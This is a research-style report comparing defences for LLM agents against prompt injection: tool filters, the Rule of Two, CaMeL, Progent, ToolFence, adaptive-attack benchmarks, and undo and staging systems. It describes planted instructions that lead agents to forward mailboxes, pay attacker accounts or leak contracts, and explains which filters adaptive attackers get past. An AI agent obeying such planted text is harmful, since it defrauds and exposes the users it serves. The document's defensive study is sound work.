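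The invoice company example shows how much the missing numbers matter. The company receives ten hostile documents a month, each of which could cost it £50,000. If its agent relied only on trained resistance and 0.2% of attacks succeeded, the expected loss would be £1,000 a month. If attackers sent a thousand documents instead of ten, the expected loss would be £100,000. Capping the damage from each successful attack at £500 would reduce these losses to £10 and £1,000 a month.

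The company also can't assume that the average rate applies to its own agent. Ten hostile documents a month would lead to an expected loss of £2,700 at the 0.54% average in the computer-use test, but £37,500 at the 7.5% rate in the one weak scenario.

Real attackers may succeed less often than the ones in these tests because, as Anthropic points out, they usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. They may also succeed more often, because they can wait for a new technique and then use it against every company with the same model. A company can estimate the number of attacks from its own records, but the estimate will be too low if its detectors miss some.

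Benchmarks also count every successful attack equally. In Gray Swan's scenarios, a leaked document and a fraudulent payment each count as one, although the harm from a leak could range from negligible to ruinous depending on the company. To estimate the damage, a company has to examine what its own agent can access, as David C advises.

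## Experiments on permissions and data-flow rules

Permissions and data-flow rules can stop attacks that detectors miss, but they also block some legitimate work. Experiments therefore have to measure both how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent still completes.

### Least privilege

Most limits on agents apply the principle of least privilege: a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) takes this principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting information in computers. It also applies three of that paper's other principles to agents: complete mediation (checking every action), fail-safe defaults (refusing anything that no rule allows), and economy of mechanism (keeping the checking software small so that people can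 verify it).

A developer can set the simplest limits before the agent starts. An assistant that only summarises mail needs read-only access to the mailbox, and one that sends a weekly report to the finance director needs a single fixed recipient.

A tool filter is a simple rule that limits which tools an agent can use for each task. A model chooses the tools it needs from the user's request, before it reads anything else, and software disables the rest. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, tested a tool filter with the language model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that Liu used to test detectors. The filter cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 1.5%. But it also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking from 66.3% to 48.3%, a relative drop of more than a quarter.

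Other rules restrict combinations of permissions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned users who themselves connect tools to an agent about combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. A tool may be harmless on its own but become dangerous when the user adds another.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a broader version, which Meta illustrates with an email bot much like the manager's assistant. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes the rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

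- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* says an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Willison's trifecta is about data theft, while Meta's rule also covers actions that change state, such as deleting files or making false payments.

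The rule allows three designs for the email assistant. It could read strangers' mail and the manager's files, but not send or change anything. It could read strangers' mail and reply to it, but have no access to the files or older mail. Or it could search the files and send mail, but open messages only from colleagues.

Meta's diagram marks any two properties as "safe", which is too strong because the second design could still tell a customer something false. The rule also applies only within a session, so an assistant that saves a planted note in one session might act on it in another, when it has different permissions.

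### Six patterns for restricted agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents could do safely. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

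| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own message |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text. | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Change the answer about its own document |
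| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools. Another, without tools, reads untrusted text and stores its answers where the first can use them but not read them. | Change the stored answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any untrusted text arrives. | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply. | Influence which tool the model calls, but not how it words the reply |

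Suppose a company asks an agent to find this month's invoices among its files and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might follow instructions planted in one file and send the other files to the attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Planted instructions can still cause a file to be counted as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved that by submitting a fake invoice.

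The same pattern helps the recruiter less, because a CV with planted text could still change its own assessment.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by planning in advance, because the order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. Narisetty and colleagues give a common counterexample, in which a user asks the agent to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request, so a stranger's text has to affect what the agent does. They call such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence.

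### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns, and also labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Suppose the manager writes, "Send the March budget to the address in Dana's latest email." Dana works for the company's accountants.

1. A privileged model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds Dana's latest email, extracts an address, opens the budget and sends it to that address.
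2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and permitted readers. The privileged model never sees the email's text.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. If the email also contains planted instructions to forward the whole mailbox, this model has no tools with which to obey. The most it can do is return the wrong address.
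4. The address inherits the email's label. The budget has its own label, which lists the people allowed to read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy allows the budget to go only to its permitted readers, the message can go to Dana if she is one of them. For any other address, the interpreter refuses or asks the manager.

CaMeL never needs to recognise the email as hostile. But if the manager had asked for a summary of Dana's email, planted text could have made the summary false, and CaMeL doesn't try to prevent that. Data can also leak through side channels, which are aspects of a program's behaviour that reveal something about its data, such as whether it stops with an error. Narisetty and colleagues note that Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two side channels in CaMeL, their own system.

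Narisetty and colleagues also report CaMeL's original results, in which an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% without CaMeL. None of the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop were successful. The agent processed nearly three times as much text with CaMeL as without it. In later tests with other models, the loss of useful work was much larger.

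### Checking each tool call

Progent and ToolFence check each tool call before it runs, without changing the agent's loop. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on the call's arguments, such as a recipient or an amount. Software blocks any call that no rule allows.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so a model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains planted text telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent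 blocks the agent's attempt and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary.

The difficulty is that Alice's list and the planted text both arrived by email and both asked for new permissions. Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, software that works out whether logical conditions can be true, checks whether a proposed rule change only narrows the agent's permissions for every possible argument. If so, the change takes effect automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. If planted text fools the model that proposes rules, the agent therefore gains no new permissions as long as the approver refuses the expansion.

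Attacks that use an allowed tool are harder to stop. A rule that lets the agent pay bills doesn't by itself prevent it from paying the attacker. Li and colleagues included 85 task-attack pairs in which the attacker needed only a tool the task already used. The tool filter was noticeably weaker against these than against attacks that needed another tool.

If the manager writes "pay £100 to Hartley Supplies", the policy can fix both the payee and the amount. But if the manager asks the agent to pay the supplier named in a bill, the request doesn't contain the correct account number. ToolFence therefore specifies where each argument may come from. A sensitive argument must match either a value in the user's request or a specified field in a specified tool's output. The agent may choose harmless arguments freely. An account number from an unrelated email fails the check even if the tool and the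 amount are right. ToolFence also limits how often the agent may use each permission, so a planted message can't make it pay the same bill twice.

These checks on arguments provide much of the protection against attacks. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test with Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The share of tasks completed under attack barely changed, from 44.3% to 45.0%.

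Knowing where a value came from doesn't show that it is correct. If the attacker wrote the bill, the account number comes from the right source but can still be the attacker's. In another test, ToolFence's full set of rules allowed only five of 285 unauthorised calls, and all five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

### How far ToolFence's results carry over

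Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with other defences on four benchmarks. AgentDojo plants attacks in the output of tools. ASB also plants them in an agent's stored memory, and MCPTox puts them in the descriptions of the tools themselves. AgentLAB spreads each attack over several records that the agent reads during a long task. The table gives the results for Qwen3-max.

| | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
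|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ASB attack success | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox attack success | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB attack success | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

ToolFence and CaMeL both achieved perfect security on AgentDojo, but ToolFence reduced useful work by only two percentage points, compared with 23 for CaMeL. On a sample of 200 cases, the agent took an average of 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

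Two perfect scores on AgentDojo didn't predict safety elsewhere. Nearly a third of AgentLAB's attacks succeeded against ToolFence. When an attack develops over many steps, each step can look like a normal part of the task, so a rule that checks a single call has little basis for blocking it.

Li and colleagues tested their own system, ToolFence, against attacks that did not adapt to it. An automated attacker had refined the AgentLAB attacks beforehand, but not against ToolFence. The attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is therefore weaker evidence than the same result against an attacker who had time to probe ToolFence.

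### Ten defences against the same adaptive attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten other defences against that kind of attacker. A language model wrote an attack, received only its success rate as feedback, and used that to write another, for six rounds. The model was told the general kinds of defence in use, but not which one it was attacking. Each attack had to work across several user requests, because a real attacker who plants text on a web page can't know what its readers will ask their agents to do.

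The main test used 57 tasks and 389 pairs of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel simulations. Two of the defences change the prompt. One adds a reminder not to follow instructions in tool outputs, and the other, called spotlighting, puts markers around those outputs. Four filters remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. The remaining four defences constrain the agent's actions. Among these, DRIFT plans the agent's steps from the user's request and has a model check its actual steps against the plan, and ROPE blocks sensitive arguments whose values come from untrusted text. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model.

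| Defence | Kind | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
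| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | Action limits | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Action limits | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Action limits | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Action limits | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

Adapting the attacks made them far more successful against three of the filters but hardly more successful against Progent, ROPE or CaMeL. This is the best evidence so far that action limits withstand adaptive attacks better than detectors do. The result for DRIFT fits this explanation, because it was the only one of the four action limits that adaptation clearly weakened, and it relies on a model to judge instructions while the agent is running.

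Ma and colleagues required each adaptive attack to be new, so it sometimes did worse than the fixed one, whereas a real attacker could use whichever worked better. Ma's team also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT against versions with a cheaper supporting model, so an attacker who practised on the real versions might do better. Several of the researchers, including Ma, created ROPE.

CaMeL was the safest of the ten defences but usually reduced task completion the most. Across five models, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 25 to 51 percentage points, far more than the seven points reported for o3 under attack. CaMeL requires a model to write a correct program before seeing the data, and o3 may have been better at this. General ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed the most tasks of the five without a defence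 and had the largest drop with CaMeL.

As in the invoice example, a limit is less useful when few attacks succeed without it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, seven of the 389 adaptive attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 40 of the 57 tasks. Progent and CaMeL each reduced the number of successful attacks to two, but the agent completed 36 tasks with Progent and only 23 with CaMeL. A company would have to consider the five prevented attacks very harmful to give up 17 tasks by using CaMeL, as it might if each attack could empty a bank account.

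Even Progent can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes when those tasks are less predictable. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 more open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and everyday errands. When there was no attack, an agent using GPT-4o mini completed 28 tasks with neither defense, 26 under ROPE and four under Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded 12.7% of the time against Progent and 2.9% against ROPE. A company should therefore test a limit on its own agent's tasks before deciding whether the loss of usefulness is acceptable.

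### Vague requests make attacks easier

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. In a fully specified request, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new address for the bank's records. In a second kind, the user names the action but the agent has to find a detail in outside text, as when the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file. In the vaguest kind, the user leaves the action itself open, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list.

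Against GPT-4o mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43% of cases with fully specified requests, 64% of those with a missing detail and 88% of those that left the action open. PIGuard didn't remove this difference. When the attacker adapted, it succeeded in 17% of the fully specified cases and 54% of those that left the action open. If a user has told the agent to do whatever a page asks, hostile text on that page can look much like the legitimate text, which makes it harder for a filter to detect.

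Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. For many of the vaguest requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read information. This restriction blocks attacks, but it would also prevent the agent from doing most tasks on a to-do list.

Only four AgentDojo tasks left the action open, so the exact percentages for that group are uncertain. Two of AgentDyn's three task groups showed the same pattern. The exception was everyday errands, where the undefended agent was highly vulnerable no matter how precise the request was.

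Users can therefore protect themselves better by giving specific instructions. The software can enforce the payee and amount in "Pay £240 to Hartley Supplies", but "deal with my post" specifies neither.

### Policies written by people and by models

How far planted text can weaken a policy depends on who writes the policy and when. If a developer writes a rule in advance that the assistant may send mail only to approved recipients, nothing in an email can change it. An attacker also cannot influence rules that a model writes from the user's request alone, although the model may misunderstand the request. Planted text can weaken the rules if a model changes them after reading untrusted text. Part of the protection then depends on the model recognising hostile text, and that part is a detecting barrier with its own miss rate.

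Progent's test results depend heavily on the model that writes its policies. Shi and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. To imitate a careless user, the researchers set the approver to accept every expansion of the agent's permissions. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing in these tests, and the results mostly show that GPT-4o wrote good policies. The initial policies, which GPT-4o wrote before reading any untrusted text, already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

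Progent also has a model decide, without seeing the tool's output, whether a policy might need updating. A second step reads the output and writes the new rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that this still relies on a model to filter out malicious instructions, and that hostile output could loosen the rules. The solver prevents the rules from being loosened silently, but an attacker might still persuade whoever approves the change.

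In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested this weakness. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo simulations, paired each with every attack goal, and ran the whole test three times. They used the standard attack and also wrote one aimed at the model that updates the policy.

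| Simulation | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack on the policy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack on the policy model did no better overall than the standard attack. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the agent ignored the planted text there even without a defence. In the other two simulations, Progent reduced average attack success from about 39% without a defence to 6% under the standard attack and 4% under the attack on the policy model.

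This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single attack by hand, and they suggest that the wording aimed at the policy model may have made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack in their test fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model for each task.

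ToolFence has a similar weak point. When a task needs a permission that the original rules left out, a separate model decides whether to grant it. In the test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing this reviewer reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8% and hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. But Li and colleagues found that attacks spread over several records could make a harmful step look necessary, and the reviewer sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

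A person could approve expansions instead. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a reviewer might be able to consider each one carefully. But Li and colleagues warn that users accept the vast majority of permission requests.

A company can also combine the two kinds of policy. Progent checks fixed rules first, and a model can't allow anything they forbid. For the email assistant, a developer could forbid all payments to new suppliers and let a model write the rules for reading files and answering colleagues. A misled model could then loosen the rules for files and replies, but not the ban on payments.

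### What the scores leave out

AgentDojo and similar benchmarks count an attack as successful when the agent takes a particular action for the attacker. They measure little of the harm that can occur within actions the user wanted. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the text an agent writes and attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text on a product page that leads a shopping agent to prefer that product to other valid choices.

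Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Under a fixed plan, text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the boss reads. Replying to a hostile email is worse, because the attacker is then the correct recipient. A rule that checks only recipients, such as a list of approved addresses, would allow the reply even if planted text had led the assistant to include confidential information. CaMeL's labels could stop this if the policy treated the information as private.

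Somebody also has to write the policies, and the scores don't include that work. CaMeL needs detailed policies for each set of tools, so Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn test. They report that when AgentDyn's developers tried CaMeL, it stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any model. ToolFence needs a reviewed list of tools that records what each one does and which of its arguments are sensitive. A company that often adds tools would have to keep updating the list.

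Systems that track data also depend on correct labels. Most label whatever the user types as trusted, so pasted text is a weak point, as it is for trained resistance. Narisetty and colleagues point to a similar risk in FIDES, another system that labels data, where text counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A fail-safe default would treat unlabeled text as untrusted.

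## Reversible actions

Permissions and data-flow rules don't stop an agent from misusing an action that its task requires. An assistant that has to edit a company's files can follow planted instructions and ruin one of them. But if the company can restore the file, the attack does little damage.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early system for running agents that builds on this idea. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than a proposed action, so the agent should act first and the user should be able to undo anything unwanted. For actions that can't be undone, GoEX uses "damage confinement", such as letting the agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues report no tests of how often the undo works.

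### Four ways to undo an action

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state that the company can restore later. It restores only what it covers. Version control programs such as Git record changes to chosen files so that programmers can restore earlier versions. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that saving files this way leaves out installed programs and running services. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that restoring files alone leaves running programs in a state that doesn't match the restored files.

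The saved copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't change or delete it, so the email assistant's backup belongs under a separate account. The assistant's own account should have no permission to alter or remove old copies. The company has to keep copies for longer than it takes to notice damage. If it keeps them for seven days and someone finds a corrupted spreadsheet ten days after the damage, every remaining copy has the same corruption.

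Staging means that the agent's changes take effect only after a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies file changes to a "shadow" copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. The agent can see its own changes and keep working, but nobody else can see them until the system approves the whole task. Staging works only if every change passes through the system, which can't undo a change that a tool makes through another channel.

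A delay holds an action for a set time before it takes effect so that a person can cancel it. Someone has to check the held actions before the time runs out, and the agent must not be able to shorten the wait.

A compensating action makes up for something that has already happened, as a refund does for a charge. Compensation requires a correct reverse action and often another party's cooperation. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that starts a cloud server. Restoring the local files leaves the server running, so the software also has to tell the cloud provider to shut it down. The order matters when steps depend on each other, so the method in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reverses later steps before the ones they relied on. It returns an error if a compensating action fails.

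GoEX can ask a language model to write the reverse action, though developers can supply their own. According to *POLAR* (2026), another system, SagaLLM, generates its compensating actions when it plans the task. Generating them that early is probably safer against hostile input, for the same reason that a permission rule is safer if a model writes it before reading untrusted text.

### Which actions can be undone

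Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Common actions differ widely by this standard:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What may remain |
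|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file | Yes, with a copy from before the edit | Damage to edits that other people made later |
| Deleting a record | Yes, with a copy that the agent couldn't delete | Decisions that people made while the record was missing |
| Paying | Sometimes, through the bank or a refund | Fees, or the whole loss if the recipient refuses |
| Sending a message | No, once it has left | Whatever the recipient learned or did, even after a correction |
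| Disclosing a secret | No | The outsider's knowledge of it |

The name of an action often isn't enough to tell how easily it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs with unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and all three lost the text in a more elaborate editor. When Sufi reviewed the draft labels for 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the drafts. Of the rest, 67 put the tool in a class of actions that are harder to undo.

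How common irreversible actions are depends on whether one counts tools or tool calls. Waghmare and Sufi list 536 tools, of which 203 can change something, and label 115 of those (57%) as irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. The list counts every tool once, however rarely agents use it, whereas almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents edit the same files many times. Claude classified the calls, and it often couldn't tell what happened after them. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would take one or two irreversible actions in that time.

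### Destruction and disclosure

Reversibility protects well against destruction, which the company can repair from its own copy, but not against disclosure, which leaves a copy with someone else. If the assistant forwards a confidential contract to an attacker, deleting the sent message from the manager's mailbox doesn't delete the attacker's copy. A leaked password is a partial exception because the company can replace it, which stops further use but doesn't recover anything the attacker has already read.

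Holding a message back works much better than sending it and trying to make up for it afterwards. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Atomix* with software that lets an agent make cancellable bookings immediately but holds its emails until the whole task succeeds. They interrupted tasks in five ways, including tool failures and timeouts, and counted the emails that should not have been sent.

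| Method | Unwanted emails that left, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring an earlier checkpoint and continuing | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Atomix, with email correctly labelled | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have been sent. The mislabelled case shows how important it is to classify actions correctly as reversible or irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any unrecognised tool as irreversible.

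An email that an attacker causes the assistant to send is harder to stop than the emails in this test. In each trial, something went wrong that caused Atomix to cancel the message. If planted text leads the assistant to send a contract to a stranger, no tool fails and the task appears to succeed, so Atomix would release the message. Atomix doesn't provide a check that examines the task before release, but developers can attach one. It would be a detector much like the filter on outgoing text.

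An agent can leak data through actions that don't look like sending, such as opening a web page. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and identified the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Under a simple rule that users must approve any action that writes or sends, the agent would have stopped for approval in 18 of them. Under their own rule, which sorts actions by reversibility, it would have stopped in all 29, because the rule treats opening a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read any data. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their rule required 1,904 approvals and the simple rule required 1,895, so sorting by reversibility didn't save users any work in this test.

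### Undoing depends on noticing

Making an agent's actions reversible limits damage only if someone notices that something is wrong and undoes them. Detection is therefore still necessary, but it does not have to be fast.

Consider the invoice company again. Its classifier misses one hostile document a month, and each one leads to a false payment of £50,000. If payments are final within a minute, almost nobody will notice in time, and the expected loss stays close to £50,000. Now suppose the bank holds each payment for *h* hours, and staff take an average of *τ* hours to notice a false one. If they are equally likely to notice in any hour, the chance that they miss it throughout the hold is e^(−*h*/*τ*), and:

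expected loss = *N* × *m* × *S* × e^(−*h*/*τ*)

| Average time to notice | Expected monthly loss with a 24-hour hold | Expected monthly loss with a 72-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | £900 | Under £1 |
| 24 hours | £18,400 | £2,500 |
| 72 hours | £35,800 | £18,400 |

The hold lets a person check the payment the next morning, so software doesn't have to settle the question in seconds. A clerk can phone the supplier on a known number and ask whether its bank details have changed, which the classifier couldn't do. If the company pays 20 new accounts a month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls cost about £133 a month at £40 an hour.

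If nobody checks the queue, the hold only postpones the theft by a day. The formula is also valid only if staff are always at work. A payment that enters the queue at six on Friday evening is sent at six on Saturday, before anyone returns, and an attacker can time an invoice to take advantage of this. The company should count the hold in working hours. It could also hold only payments to new accounts, so that regular suppliers don't wait an extra day.

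Damage to files usually allows more time, but how much depends on how visible the damage is. Staff may notice a deleted folder the same day, whereas one altered figure in a spreadsheet could go unnoticed for months. By then, restoring an old copy can erase work done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, eight cases included later work by a colleague, and restoring the whole file erased that work in all eight. Software that merged the versions preserved the colleague's work every time, but it removed the agent's change only in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, it left the decision to a person.

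### What the prototypes achieved

Few tests have measured how well undo works, and most of those used accidental faults instead of attacks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any way to roll back a change, and methods for undoing effects outside the agent's own system were even rarer.

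The most relevant security test is of Cordon. Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks in which an agent would do something harmful, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the harm occurred in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. This result depends on detection as well as staging, because Cordon had to recognise the harm before discarding it. For example, it cancelled one set of deletions because their number exceeded a threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could delete fewer files at a time. The tasks also centred on the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules cover.

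In a separate test of the undo itself, Chen and colleagues ran five failed tasks three times each, rolled back the bad step and checked whether work could continue. Cordon succeeded in all 15 trials, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. Two ordinary Git commands took 11 and 12 milliseconds and succeeded in none, because they left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Git with an additional clean-up step succeeded in 12.

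These systems mostly slow agents down, whereas tight permissions often prevent them from completing tasks. Cordon increased the average task time by 23%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, when it sent every risky action to a person who approved it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* reports a slowdown of 14.5%. An agent completed 90% of harmless tasks from τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference that Chen and colleagues attribute to chance. Undo can also make an agent more useful. *AgentRewind* (2026) compared agents that could return to an earlier checkpoint with agents that had to carry on after a mistake. Rewinding raised both of the paper's scores by 7 to 26 percentage points in all three agent programs tested.

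Recovery works less well when the agent can't tell what has already happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool complete an action, such as renewing a subscription, and then cuts off the confirmation. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could normally complete. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53.3% of trials.

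One remedy is to give each request a unique label so that the server ignores repeats. This eliminated duplicates in the three tasks whose servers supported the labels, but across all 12 tasks the duplicate rate fell only to 45.4%. Compensating actions can also be duplicated. If the confirmation of a refund goes missing, the agent may pay it twice. Later tests with commercial models also found a gap between how well agents handle ordinary tasks and how well they recover from failures.

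Undoing the damage from an attack, unlike undoing an accidental fault, can leave behind the hostile text that caused it. *Planarian* (2026) restores the agent's files and databases but deliberately leaves the prompt alone, so that the agent remembers which attempts failed. After an injection, that prompt still contains the planted text, and the agent may do the same damage again. AgentRewind is a better starting point because it removes the abandoned steps from the prompt and keeps a note of what went wrong. The company would also have to delete the hostile email from the mailbox, or the assistant could read it again on its next run.

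## What deployed products and their developers report

Researchers tested Cordon, Atomix and similar systems on their own tasks. Commercial agents run in millions of sessions, for users who mostly want to get on with their work. The companies that sell these agents have begun to publish what they learned, and their figures suggest that human approval of an agent's actions is a much weaker safeguard than most designs assumed.

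### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage the failure could do. These correspond roughly to *m* and *S* in the formula for expected loss. Anthropic thinks training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and people give them more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now routinely grants that much access because its developers get more done that way.

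Anthropic considers two ways to limit the damage an agent can do. A person can supervise the agent's actions, or the company can contain the agent by restricting what it can do. Most of Anthropic's engineering effort has gone into containment, which works the same way whether the threat comes from a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself.

Anthropic advises containing the agent first and steering the model's behaviour second. The NCSC gives much the same advice to developers who can't train their own models. Anthropic's agreement is stronger evidence for putting containment first because it can train its own models.

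### Three designs and what each can reach

On the chat site claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container, an isolated space on Anthropic's servers. The files in it last only for the session. The code can't access the user's computer, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and its other customers. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's own files.

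Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's machine and needs those files. At first it could read freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the folder boundary in this mode is only a permission prompt, so a command the user approves can write anywhere the user can.

Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Commands inside it can read files, but they can write only in the workspace and have no network access by default. Because they can read so much, preventing leaks depends mostly on the network block. A program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can get a command to run outside it.

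Claude Cowork is for office work, and its users are less likely to understand commands. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. On the user's disk, the code can see only Claude's settings folder and the folder the user chooses to mount, or make visible inside the machine. Passwords stay outside the machine. The user can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. With the last option, an agent could presumably still overwrite a file's contents, so a backup remains useful.

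| | Container | Operating-system sandbox | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's machine | A simulated computer on the user's machine |
| What code can reach | Temporary files | Files on the machine to read, and the workspace to change | The folders that the user mounts |
| What code can't reach | The user's computer | Files outside the workspace to change, and the network by default | The rest of the disk and stored passwords |
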